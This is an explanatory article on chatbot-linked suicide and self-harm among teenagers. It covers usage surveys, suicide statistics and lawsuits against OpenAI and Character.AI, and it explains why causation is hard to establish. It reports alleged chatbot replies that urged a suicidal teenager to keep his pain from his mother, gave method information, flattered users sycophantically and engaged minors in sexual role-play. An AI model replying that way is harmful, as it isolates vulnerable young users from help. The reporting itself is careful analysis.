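# Chatbot-linked harm to teenagers and why it is hard to prevent at scale

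## What teenagers use chatbots for, and how common suicidal thoughts are

Chatbot-linked harm to teenagers is injury or death, most often through suicide or self-harm, that follows a teenager's conversations with an AI chatbot. Families and US states have sued several chatbot makers over such cases, and the two sides usually disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm. Prevention is hard partly because most American teenagers now use chatbots, and many teenagers think about suicide whether or not they use one.

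Anyone in distress in the US can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. Elsewhere, the online directory Find a Helpline lists free services by country.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to estimate what text is likely to come next. The model works in tokens, which are short words or bits of longer ones. When someone sends a message, the software adds it to the conversation so far and feeds it all to the model, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the reply ends.

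After this first stage, a model only continues text in the style of its training data. Companies then train it further, on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, until it mostly answers helpfully and politely. This training doesn't store a list of approved answers. If a 14-year-old writes that she wants to disappear, the model generates its reply token by token, just as it would for a question about photosynthesis, and it may reply differently to the same message tomorrow.

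The company that runs the product usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Users don't normally see them. Different system prompts can make the same model act as a maths tutor or as a television character who is always pleased to hear from the user. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a harmful reply or its effects. Examples include training the model to respond carefully when a user mentions self-harm, using a second program to scan messages for signs of danger, showing a crisis-line number, alerting a parent, and setting an age limit.

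General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, answer in ordinary language on almost any subject. Companion chatbots play a character or offer friendship or romance. Character.AI is the most popular companion chatbot among teenagers, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of the children's media charity Common Sense Media. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The two kinds of product are fairly distinct, but their uses overlap because a teenager can also treat ChatGPT as a friend.

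### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% had used a chatbot and 28% used one every day. According to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, more than half of the daily users used one several times a day or almost constantly. That is about one in seven American teenagers. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 59% of teenagers, compared with 23% for Gemini and 20% for Meta AI.

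Most of this use is fairly mundane. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the same survey, reports that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. Still, roughly 21 million Americans are in this age group, so 12% is about two and a half million people. Parents tend to underestimate chatbot use, and about half thought their teenager used chatbots.

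In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a team led from the research institute RAND (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That is well above Pew's 12%, but the sample includes people aged 18 to 21, who were the most likely to have done this (24.1%). The published shares imply about 16% for ages 12 to 17, which is not so far from Pew's figure.

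The same group had got 13.1% in an earlier survey, which McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, described. The later article presents the difference as a rise of almost half in one year. There are some reasons to be careful with that:

- The earlier fieldwork took place in February and March 2025, so the gap is eight or nine months.
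- The wording changed. "Generative AI" became "AI chatbot", and "stressed" seems to have joined the list of feelings, which could pull in a lot of teenagers with exams coming up.
- Regular use didn't grow. In the first survey 65.5% of these users sought advice at least monthly, and in the second 42.8% did. Multiplied through, monthly users were 8.6% of all the young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second.

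So the increase seems to come from people who tried it once or hardly ever do it. Roughly three quarters of it was among under-18s, whose share rose from about 8% to about 16%, by the same subtraction as before. These figures are rough because the samples are small. In November 2025, 5.8% of those who had asked for such advice did so daily or almost daily. That would be nearly half a million people nationally, but the estimate is based on only about a dozen respondents.

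In the later survey, 91.7% of users called the advice helpful, although two-thirds of all users chose "somewhat helpful" and only a quarter "very helpful". These ratings are hard to interpret because a person may feel helped by a chatbot that simply agrees with them. McBain and colleagues raise this possibility, using the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or bad for the user.

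Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult. The first figure is probably the most relevant to prevention, because much of what protects teenagers in a crisis depends on someone nearby noticing, and usually nobody nearby knows about the conversation.

Newer surveys give higher figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds (67%) had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, who are below the minimum age of 13 on most popular chatbots. Of the children who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Of the chatbot users, 17% had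 seen something from a chatbot that they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those told a trusted adult.

The Jed Foundation (2026), a US youth suicide prevention charity, found a higher figure still. Nearly three in five of the more than 5,500 middle- and high-school students it surveyed between October 2025 and April 2026 had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. These students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so they are not a national sample. The question also covers students who seek comfort when they are far from a crisis. For example, in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas said he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

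Surveys about "AI companions" produce the highest figure. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had used one. But according to Robb, the explanation given to respondents included chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind" as well as creating a digital companion or role-playing with fictional characters. A teenager who once told a general-purpose chatbot about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes, so the 72% is not the share with an artificial boyfriend or girlfriend.

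Based on these figures, a fair guess is that between one in eight and one in three American teenagers have talked to a chatbot about a personal problem. Only about 3% of the whole RAND sample does so every week.

Cost, speed and privacy are the usual explanations for why young people turn to chatbots, but some evidence suggests that lacking anyone to confide in is another reason. For The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, the charity and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. The foundation reported that 65% of these users turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in, and that most used tools not designed for the purpose. Short-term relief was common but did not reliably last, and neutral or bad experiences were more frequent when AI took the place of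 care.

In the school survey of 5,500 students, those who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts than other students. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use adds to distress or distressed students are more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks, based on preliminary data, that both may be true.

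### How common suicidal thoughts are

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. The standard US figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which surveys high-school students every two years. In 2023, 20.4% of students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide in the previous twelve months, and 9.5% reported an attempt.

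The 2025 results are better. CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) gives 14% for serious consideration and 6% for attempts, the lowest values in a series that starts in 2015:

| Share of US high-school students, by year | Persistent sadness or hopelessness | Seriously considered suicide | Made a plan | Attempted suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30% | 18% | 15% | 9% |
| 2017 | 31% | 17% | 14% | 7% |
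| 2019 | 37% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| 2021 | 42% | 22% | 18% | 10% |
| 2023 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| 2025 | 33% | 14% | 12% | 6% |

This improvement appears in one survey after a run of worse results, and CDC classes the ten-year trend in both ideation and attempts as "no change". *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing* (Wise, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the agency omitted key data from the release. Girls remain worse off than boys on every measure. In 2025, 18% of girls and 11% of boys had seriously considered suicide, and 8% of girls and 5% of boys had attempted it.

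The fall happened while chatbot use was rising, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots are increasing suicidal thinking among teenagers in general. But we can infer very little from it about whether chatbots have harmed particular teenagers, because even a few hundred cases would be too few to noticeably change percentages like these.

Suicide deaths are much rarer than suicidal thoughts or attempts. According to US death records, between one and two thousand teenagers aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, most of them boys. Of the country's roughly 17 million high-school students, the 14% who seriously considered suicide in a year number about 2.4 million, more than a thousand for every death. It is hopeful that nearly all of them survive, but this also makes the few who will die extremely hard to identify in advance.

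Suicidal thoughts typically first appear in the teens and become much more common from about age 12, although US adults die by suicide at higher rates than teenagers do. Suicide has no single cause, and researchers point to several risks that accumulate in these years. Depression, anxiety and other disorders often begin then. On a common account in developmental psychology, the brain systems behind strong emotion and reward mature earlier than those behind planning and self-control, so a teenager can feel something intensely and be less able to wait for it to pass. This account describes averages, and some researchers think it is too simple. Rejection by friends also hurts more at this age, and a breakup or a humiliation at school can seem permanent to someone who hasn't yet seen one pass.

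Teenagers also depend on adults to get them treatment, and many go without. McBain and colleagues cite national figures showing that 18% of those aged 12 to 17 had an episode of major depression in the past year, and that 40% of these received no mental health care. With about 26 million Americans in that age range, that is close to two million depressed teenagers without care each year. The share who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 19.2%, is close to the 19.8% who receive counselling. McBain and colleagues caution that the two measures are not equivalent, and asking a chatbot one question is not comparable to a course of therapy.

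Nobody seems to have directly measured how many teenagers both use chatbots and think about suicide. As a rough estimate, if the two were unrelated, about 1.5 million (64%) of the 2.4 million students who seriously consider suicide in a year would use chatbots, and some 670,000 would use one daily. The real overlap is probably larger, because distressed students seem more inclined to turn to AI. Most of these teenagers may never mention suicide to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but this figure covers users of all ages and only those who express this in words.

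## What the reported cases describe

Few of the teenagers who talk to a chatbot while thinking about suicide become known to the public. Almost all the known cases come from lawsuits, so the main source is usually a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Its statements are allegations until someone proves or admits them. Lawyers write complaints to win, so they pick the worst exchanges out of thousands.

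Four deaths of minors have drawn the most attention:

| Teenager | Age | Chatbot | Use before death | State of the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 14 | Character.AI | About ten months | Filed October 2024, settled without a trial |
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Character.AI | About three months | Filed September 2025, apparently settled too |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | About seven months | Filed August 2025, OpenAI denies causing the death |
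| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | About three years, the last three months in dispute | Filed October 2026, no public answer on the facts |

### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer, of Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. By her account, he withdrew to his room over those months, gave up basketball and got into trouble at school, while spending hours in romantic and sexual role-play with characters from a television series. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but seems not to have known about the app.

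Garcia's central allegation, as Arshad (2025) summarises it in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, is that the character invited the boy to join it after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, and never directed him to a helpline. The chats are more ambiguous than this suggests. In the excerpts the New York Times printed in October 2024, the character had earlier told him firmly not to hurt himself, and the last exchange did not mention suicide. A friend who remembered the earlier messages would probably have worried, but a program continuing a love story might well produce the same reply whether or not the boy was in danger.

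Character.AI said it was heartbroken and added a pop-up that shows a crisis line when a user writes about self-harm. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, disputed part of the record, telling CBS News that the user had rewritten some of the character's replies, as the app allowed, including the most sexually graphic ones. Checking this would require the full logs with their editing history, which no jury will see because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

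Juliana Peralta, of Colorado, died in November 2023, a few months before Setzer, but her case became widely known only when her parents sued almost two years later. She talked mostly to a character from a video game. The complaint alleges that other characters drew her into sexual conversations. It also alleges that when she told her favourite character she intended to kill herself, the app did not direct her to help, alert her parents or end the chat. The CBS programme 60 Minutes reviewed about 300 pages of her conversations and counted 55 times she told the character she felt suicidal.

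In an exchange that the Washington Post printed, the character urged the 13-year-old not to think that way and promised that they would work through it together. The reply was kind, but it kept her crisis inside an app where no adult could see it, so this part of the complaint is closer to an accusation of neglect than of encouragement. Character.AI did not comment on the details but said that it took users' safety very seriously.

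### Adam Raine

The Raine case has the fullest public record because the family's law firm, Edelson PC, reproduced dozens of dated exchanges in its *First Amended Complaint*. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs, the Hundred Years' War and how to become a doctor, and in October he used it to study for his driving licence.

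In late autumn he started asking why he felt no happiness and whether he had some sort of mental illness. His dog and his grandmother had recently died. In December he wrote that when his anxiety got bad, he found the thought of suicide calming.

The lawyers present this period as the start of the harm, but some of the replies they quote look fairly ordinary. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness, suggested that feeling nothing after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and asked the teenager what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. A school counsellor might have begun similarly, but would then have had to act on his answers. According to the complaint, ChatGPT did not suggest seeing a professional when he first described how he felt.

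According to the lawyers, his use grew from a few dozen "chats" a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. A "chat" here is presumably a single message, since 300 in four hours is more than one a minute.

The family alleges that from January ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts and wrote that nobody else knew. Some replies in this period were better. When he asked whether he counted as suicidal, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. After one attempt it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention.

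The allegation that matters most for prevention is that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from revealing his distress to other people. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT on 27 March about a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and it replied that for now he would be wise not to open up to her about this kind of pain. A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered the chat as the place where someone would really see him.

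In the same conversation, ChatGPT also offered to help the boy think through who might be the safest person to tell, then offered to keep the matter between the two of them. The lawyers describe this as ChatGPT making itself the gatekeeper to real-world help. OpenAI could reasonably cite the first offer in its defence. ChatGPT's reply about the sign is much harder to defend, because the boy had written plainly that he wanted someone to stop him.

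According to the complaint, ChatGPT offered in the final days to help him write a letter to his parents. It also answered practical questions about his preparations a few hours before he died on 11 April 2025. These passages quote the chat log, but the complaint gives inconsistent dates for his remark about not wanting his parents to blame themselves. One paragraph places it five days before his death, and another places it the day before. The error is small, but nobody had yet tested the chronology when the lawyers filed the complaint.

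Some of the lawyers' counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. They counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. But a chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a teenager's messages, and replies that give a suicide hotline number may also count as mentions. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued.

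Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about helping users in distress. A spokesperson offered the company's sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. According to Arshad, the post promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and described GPT-5, released that month, as less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

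OpenAI responded in full in a court filing three months later. The company called the death a tragedy and wrote that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the filing, ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had several significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it.

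According to TechCrunch and NBC News, OpenAI also wrote in the filing that Adam was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam.

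The two sides disagree less about the facts than they appear to in this exchange, because the family's complaint gives some support to both of OpenAI's main factual points. In it, the family concedes that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources, and that in March it responded to his most explicit messages by gently suggesting that he reach out for help. The complaint also quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

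Everything ChatGPT did besides referring him remains in dispute. By the lawyers' count of his mentions of suicide, 100 referrals would be about one for every two mentions, which is a lot. But a person who gave a boy a hotline number and then went back to answering his questions about methods would get little credit for the number. If the reply about the sign was reported accurately and in full, the referrals do little to excuse it.

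Outsiders can't check how fairly either side has quoted the transcripts, because OpenAI gave them to the court under seal. The company said it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. Readers have only the lawyers' excerpts and the company's description of the rest.

### Mathias Habib and Amaurie Lacey

Adam Raine's long history of suicidal thoughts is central to OpenAI's defence. According to his family, Mathias Habib had no such history for the company to cite.

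Mathias, the youngest of five siblings, lived in Lebanon and died on 22 April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his case among thirteen complaints that eight US states and several private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy and litigation group that represents his family, describes him as a healthy boy at the top of his class with no history of mental health issues, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

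The teenager had used ChatGPT since 2023. He used it for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which quotes his father as saying that the family never worried about it. The conversations turned to nihilism and the meaning of life in January 2026, according to the Egyptian newspaper Youm7's report on the complaint, *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026).

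Accounts differ slightly on who brought up philosophy. According to Tech Justice Law, the chatbot led Mathias into it unprompted. According to The San Francisco Focal, the shift came when he mentioned a book he was reading about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT then allegedly acted as a mentor and introduced darker existential ideas without being asked. So Mathias seems to have raised the subject, and the family claims the chatbot supplied the pessimism.

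In late March he asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. The family alleges that it answered approvingly, that it elsewhere described suicide in admiring terms, and that it did not end the conversation or alert anyone. The complaint says that on the day he died, he told ChatGPT about arrangements that made sense only if he expected to be dead, and that it helped him with them. The family also alleges that OpenAI knew his age.

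The alleged approval would be about as clear a failure as a chatbot can produce, but the words the family quotes may have answered a different message. Youm7 reports that the reply came about six minutes after his question. ChatGPT normally answers within seconds, or a minute or two at most, so the full transcript may contain other messages in between.

The philosophical lines are harder to judge. One line the newspaper lists is a famous saying of Socrates that appears in most introductions to philosophy, and a 15-year-old discussing Camus is not usually a warning sign. The family argues that the replies built on each other until the boy believed them, which nobody can assess from a handful of quoted lines.

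Even the amount of conversation is unclear. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the lawyers describes months of philosophical talk. The father also counts 32 uses of two words for flourishing in three sessions. Either way, it seems to have been much less than Adam Raine's four hours a day.

"No history" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that nobody had diagnosed or noticed anything. A bright teenager who keeps up at school can hide a lot. The RAND survey found that most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell no one about it. The police may have looked carefully, but they were not conducting a psychiatric investigation.

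OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the facts of this case. In the wider litigation, which now combines 33 lawsuits before one San Francisco judge, it argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. This legal defence does not address the family's account of the conversations.

OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and it responded to the first reports about Adam Raine by saying that the newer model did better. Mathias died eight months later. If his family's account is accurate, the problem probably continued after OpenAI replaced the model that most of the earlier suits blame.

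Another ChatGPT case involves Amaurie Lacey, who died by suicide at 17. His family's suit was one of seven that two legal groups filed together in November 2025, and he was the only teenager among the seven people they concerned (Fortune, 2025). He too began using ChatGPT for help, according to his family's complaint. On their page about the case, Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the lawyers blame features of GPT-4o that tracked past conversations, mirrored users' emotions and followed up to prolong the exchange. OpenAI called the seven cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. Much less is public about his case than about Adam Raine's, so it adds little independent evidence.

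### Harmful advice short of suicide

Most of the reporting is about suicides, but lawsuits and tests also describe other harms. The clearest drug case is that of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported his family's allegations that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a combination of substances on the day he overdosed and that he followed its advice.

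He was 19, a teenager but not a minor. Ticong's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* quotes a company blog post in which OpenAI says it is training ChatGPT to notice "subtle or evolving cues" and to respond by de-escalating, withholding harmful details or suggesting safer alternatives. These are goals for later versions of ChatGPT, and the family's claim is about what an earlier version did.

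*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) mentions a chatbot that gave explicit advice on restricting calories to people seeking support in recovery from eating disorders. This seems to be Tessa, the best-known chatbot failure involving eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline in 2023 after users complained. Tessa did not serve teenagers in particular, but eating disorders often begin in the teens.

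The same researchers also simulated conversations based on 18 reported cases of severe harm, covering addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They had a model generate 2,160 variations of these cases with users of different ages, including children and teenagers, and ran each one with four models. A fifth model judged that 53% of the replies made harm less likely and 37% made it more likely.

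The second number sounds alarming, but there are some problems with treating it as a failure rate for the chatbots that teenagers use:

- The simulated users got steadily worse because the scenario required it, whereas a real person might respond to a good reply.
- The judging model saw the scenario and one reply at a time, without the earlier conversation.
- The 37% pools four quite different models, and only one of them, GPT-5, came from the company behind ChatGPT.

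The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a simpler test for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The test shows that the failures were easy to reproduce in mid-2025. It doesn't estimate what an ordinary teenager would see, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble and the developer interface may lack some of the app's safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations.

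In a December 2024 Texas lawsuit against Character.AI, the parents of a 17-year-old boy with autism alleged that one character spoke favourably to him about self-harm and that, when he complained about limits on his screen time, another expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The boy survived. The suit also concerned an 11-year-old girl who had started using the app at nine and, according to her family, encountered sexual content there for almost two years. Character.AI declined to discuss the case but said it gave teenagers a separate version of its model, designed to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely.

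Testers still found plenty of sexual role-play on the app. In 2025 the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults chat for 50 hours with 50 Character.AI characters, using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Character.AI objected that the groups had not consulted it beforehand and that it could not comment on how they had designed the test. The objection has some merit, since the testers picked the characters and did the counting, but the rate would be high even if they had overcounted considerably. Two months later, the company banned open-ended chat for under-18s.

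The problem extended beyond Character.AI. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage.

Nonfatal harms, such as dangerous diet advice and sexual conversations with chatbots, are probably far more common than deaths, but they are less well documented publicly. Few families will sue over a diet plan, and teenagers have strong reasons not to mention a sexual conversation.

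### What the cases share, and who chose them

The cases of the teenagers who died resemble each other closely. Their chatbot use began innocently, grew more personal over weeks or months, and stayed largely hidden from the adults around them. The Raines' lawyers write that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden forever if the family had not searched their son's devices.

Some of this resemblance would appear even if chatbots were harmless. More than half of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, so a teenager's use of ChatGPT will often start with homework. Teenagers also hid suicidal thoughts from their parents long before chatbots existed. When a parent sees an alarming conversation in time, they will often step in, which may prevent a death and the lawsuit that would follow. Lawsuits are also more likely to involve long use, because a single terrible answer would give lawyers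 very little to show a jury.

The replies that favoured secrecy appear in the quoted text. If the excerpts are accurate, ChatGPT did advise Adam Raine against telling his mother, regardless of what else he might have done that week. Only the Raine record contains anything so explicit. In the Peralta and Habib cases, the allegation is only that the chatbot failed to involve anyone else.

Most of these stories come from a small group of lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix note that Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with partner firms before it added four more in October 2026. The group, then called Tech Justice Law Project, also worked on the Raine case. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) credits the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign organisation, with technical expertise for that suit. The Center's *Litigation Case Study* presents the case to the public as evidence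 of a systemic problem across chatbots.

The allegations may still be true, but the same few people decide which families' cases go forward and which exchanges to quote. They also tend to describe each case in terms that suit the legal claims. Journalists then choose the most striking of these cases.

Research that relies on reported cases is also affected by which cases get reported. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues picked their six conditions partly because documented cases existed, and took exactly three cases for each. This is sensible for designing a test, but their collection can't show which harms are most common.

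The selection also leaves out cases where the family never looks at the phone, can't find a lawyer, or would rather grieve in private. The Habibs waited three months for information while the Lebanese police examined their son's devices, and a less persistent family might have given up. Conversations that ended with a teenager calling a friend or a hotline don't lead to lawsuits either, so the court record contains almost no successes to compare with the failures. Only the chatbot companies have logs of both, and they have published very little from them.

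## Whether a chatbot can be shown to have caused a death

Even the full logs would settle only part of the dispute. People who disagree about whether a chatbot "killed" a teenager are often arguing about three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The chatbot wrote something dangerous. A complete log is enough to prove this, provided it includes the times, any edits by the user and the version of the model.
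- The chatbot contributed to this death. This means that the same teenager, in the same weeks, would have been more likely to live without those replies. The log matters here too, along with medical records, messages to friends and what family and teachers saw. Nobody can rerun those weeks, so the answer is always a judgement.
- Chatbots raise the number of suicides. Proving this requires a comparison of large groups of people who differ in their chatbot use and in little else.

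A chatbot can send a teenager an appalling message without harming them. Chatbots could also contribute to some deaths and prevent an equal number of others. The total number of deaths would then stay the same, even though some families would be right that a chatbot contributed to their child's death.

Officials sometimes judge whether online material contributed to a death. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm on social media. In 2022 the coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, which had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He had data from the platforms, which showed that about 2,100 of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, liked or shared in her last six months concerned suicide, self-harm or depression.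 A coroner with a complete chat log could probably make a similar finding about a chatbot, but that would not show how many deaths chatbots had contributed to nationally.

### How many deaths coincidence would produce

Suppose chatbots have no effect on suicide. If D teenagers die by suicide in a year and a share u of teenagers use chatbots, about D × u of those who died will still have been chatbot users.

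American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), which uses the CDC's final figures for 2024, gives 487 suicides at ages 10 to 14 and 2,106 at ages 15 to 19. That makes D equal to 2,593. The right value of u depends on what counts as use:

| Kind of use | Share of teenagers (u) | Deaths among users if chatbots have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 64% | About 1,660 |
| Daily use | 28% | About 730 |
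| Emotional support or advice | 12% | About 310 |

The shares come from Pew's survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, so they apply only roughly to everyone aged 10 to 19. The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because distressed teenagers seem more inclined to turn to AI.

About 300 American families a year could lose a child who had asked a chatbot for emotional support, even if no chatbot had influenced anyone. The public knows of a handful of such cases, far fewer than coincidence alone would produce. That number mostly depends on who searched the phone and who found a lawyer, so it is almost useless as evidence that the total is high or low.

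Incident databases have the same weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes an attempt to count US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. When they included safety tests and the general articles, harm appeared to grow at least ten-thousandfold in a year.

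### Why a real effect could stay invisible

Now suppose that chatbots do raise the risk. Let r be the relative risk, which is the users' risk of suicide divided by the risk the same people would have had without the chatbot. If the ordinary risk is p, a population of N people will have Np(1 − u) deaths among non-users and Npur among users, or Np(1 + u(r − 1)) altogether. Of these, Npu(r − 1) would not have happened without chatbots. Dividing the second number by the first gives the attributable share:

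u(r − 1) / (1 + u(r − 1))

If the 12% of teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support had a 20% higher risk because of it (r = 1.2), the share of deaths attributable to that use would be 0.024 / 1.024, or 2.3%. With an illustrative 1,500 deaths a year, roughly the number at ages 13 to 17, that would be 35 deaths. But a yearly count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root through chance alone, or about 39 deaths here.

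With the CDC's count of 2,593 deaths, the effect is 61 deaths and the chance variation is about 51. A product that contributed to 61 extra deaths of young people every year would be a scandal, but a statistician looking only at the totals couldn't confidently detect the increase.

Detecting an excess is harder than this in practice, because suicide rates also change for reasons other than chance. In the American Association of Suicidology table, the rate for ages 15 to 24 rose or fell by about 5% a year on average between 2014 and 2024. It fell by more than 10% between 2021 and 2022. Using chatbots for emotional support would have to roughly double the users' suicide risk to produce an excess as large as that one-year fall.

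The trend in youth suicide rates is at least some evidence against chatbots having a very large effect. CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* reports that the rate for ages 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining*, the rates for ages 10 to 14, 15 to 19 and 20 to 24 all dropped significantly between 2021 and 2024. The drop was mainly among boys, and the rates for girls did not change significantly.

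If any chatbot use raised a teenager's risk by a fifth, the formula with u = 64% would give about 290 extra deaths a year, and something else would have had to improve a lot to offset them. That's possible, since 2021 was a pandemic peak. The figures also end in 2024, before Adam Raine's death and before much of the growth in use.

The same arithmetic limits what a population study could prove about one person. At r = 1.2, six users die for every five who would have died anyway. Even if a study firmly proved this 20% increase, there would be a five-in-six chance, based on the average alone, that a particular user who died would have died without the chatbot. The chatbot's messages to that person could change this probability a great deal.

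### What outcome studies have found

In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review for the helpline Crisis Text Line, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see what happened to their suicide risk, help-seeking or treatment. Most of the available evidence concerns adults or milder outcomes such as loneliness, or comes from collections of cases.

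The best-known experiment comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

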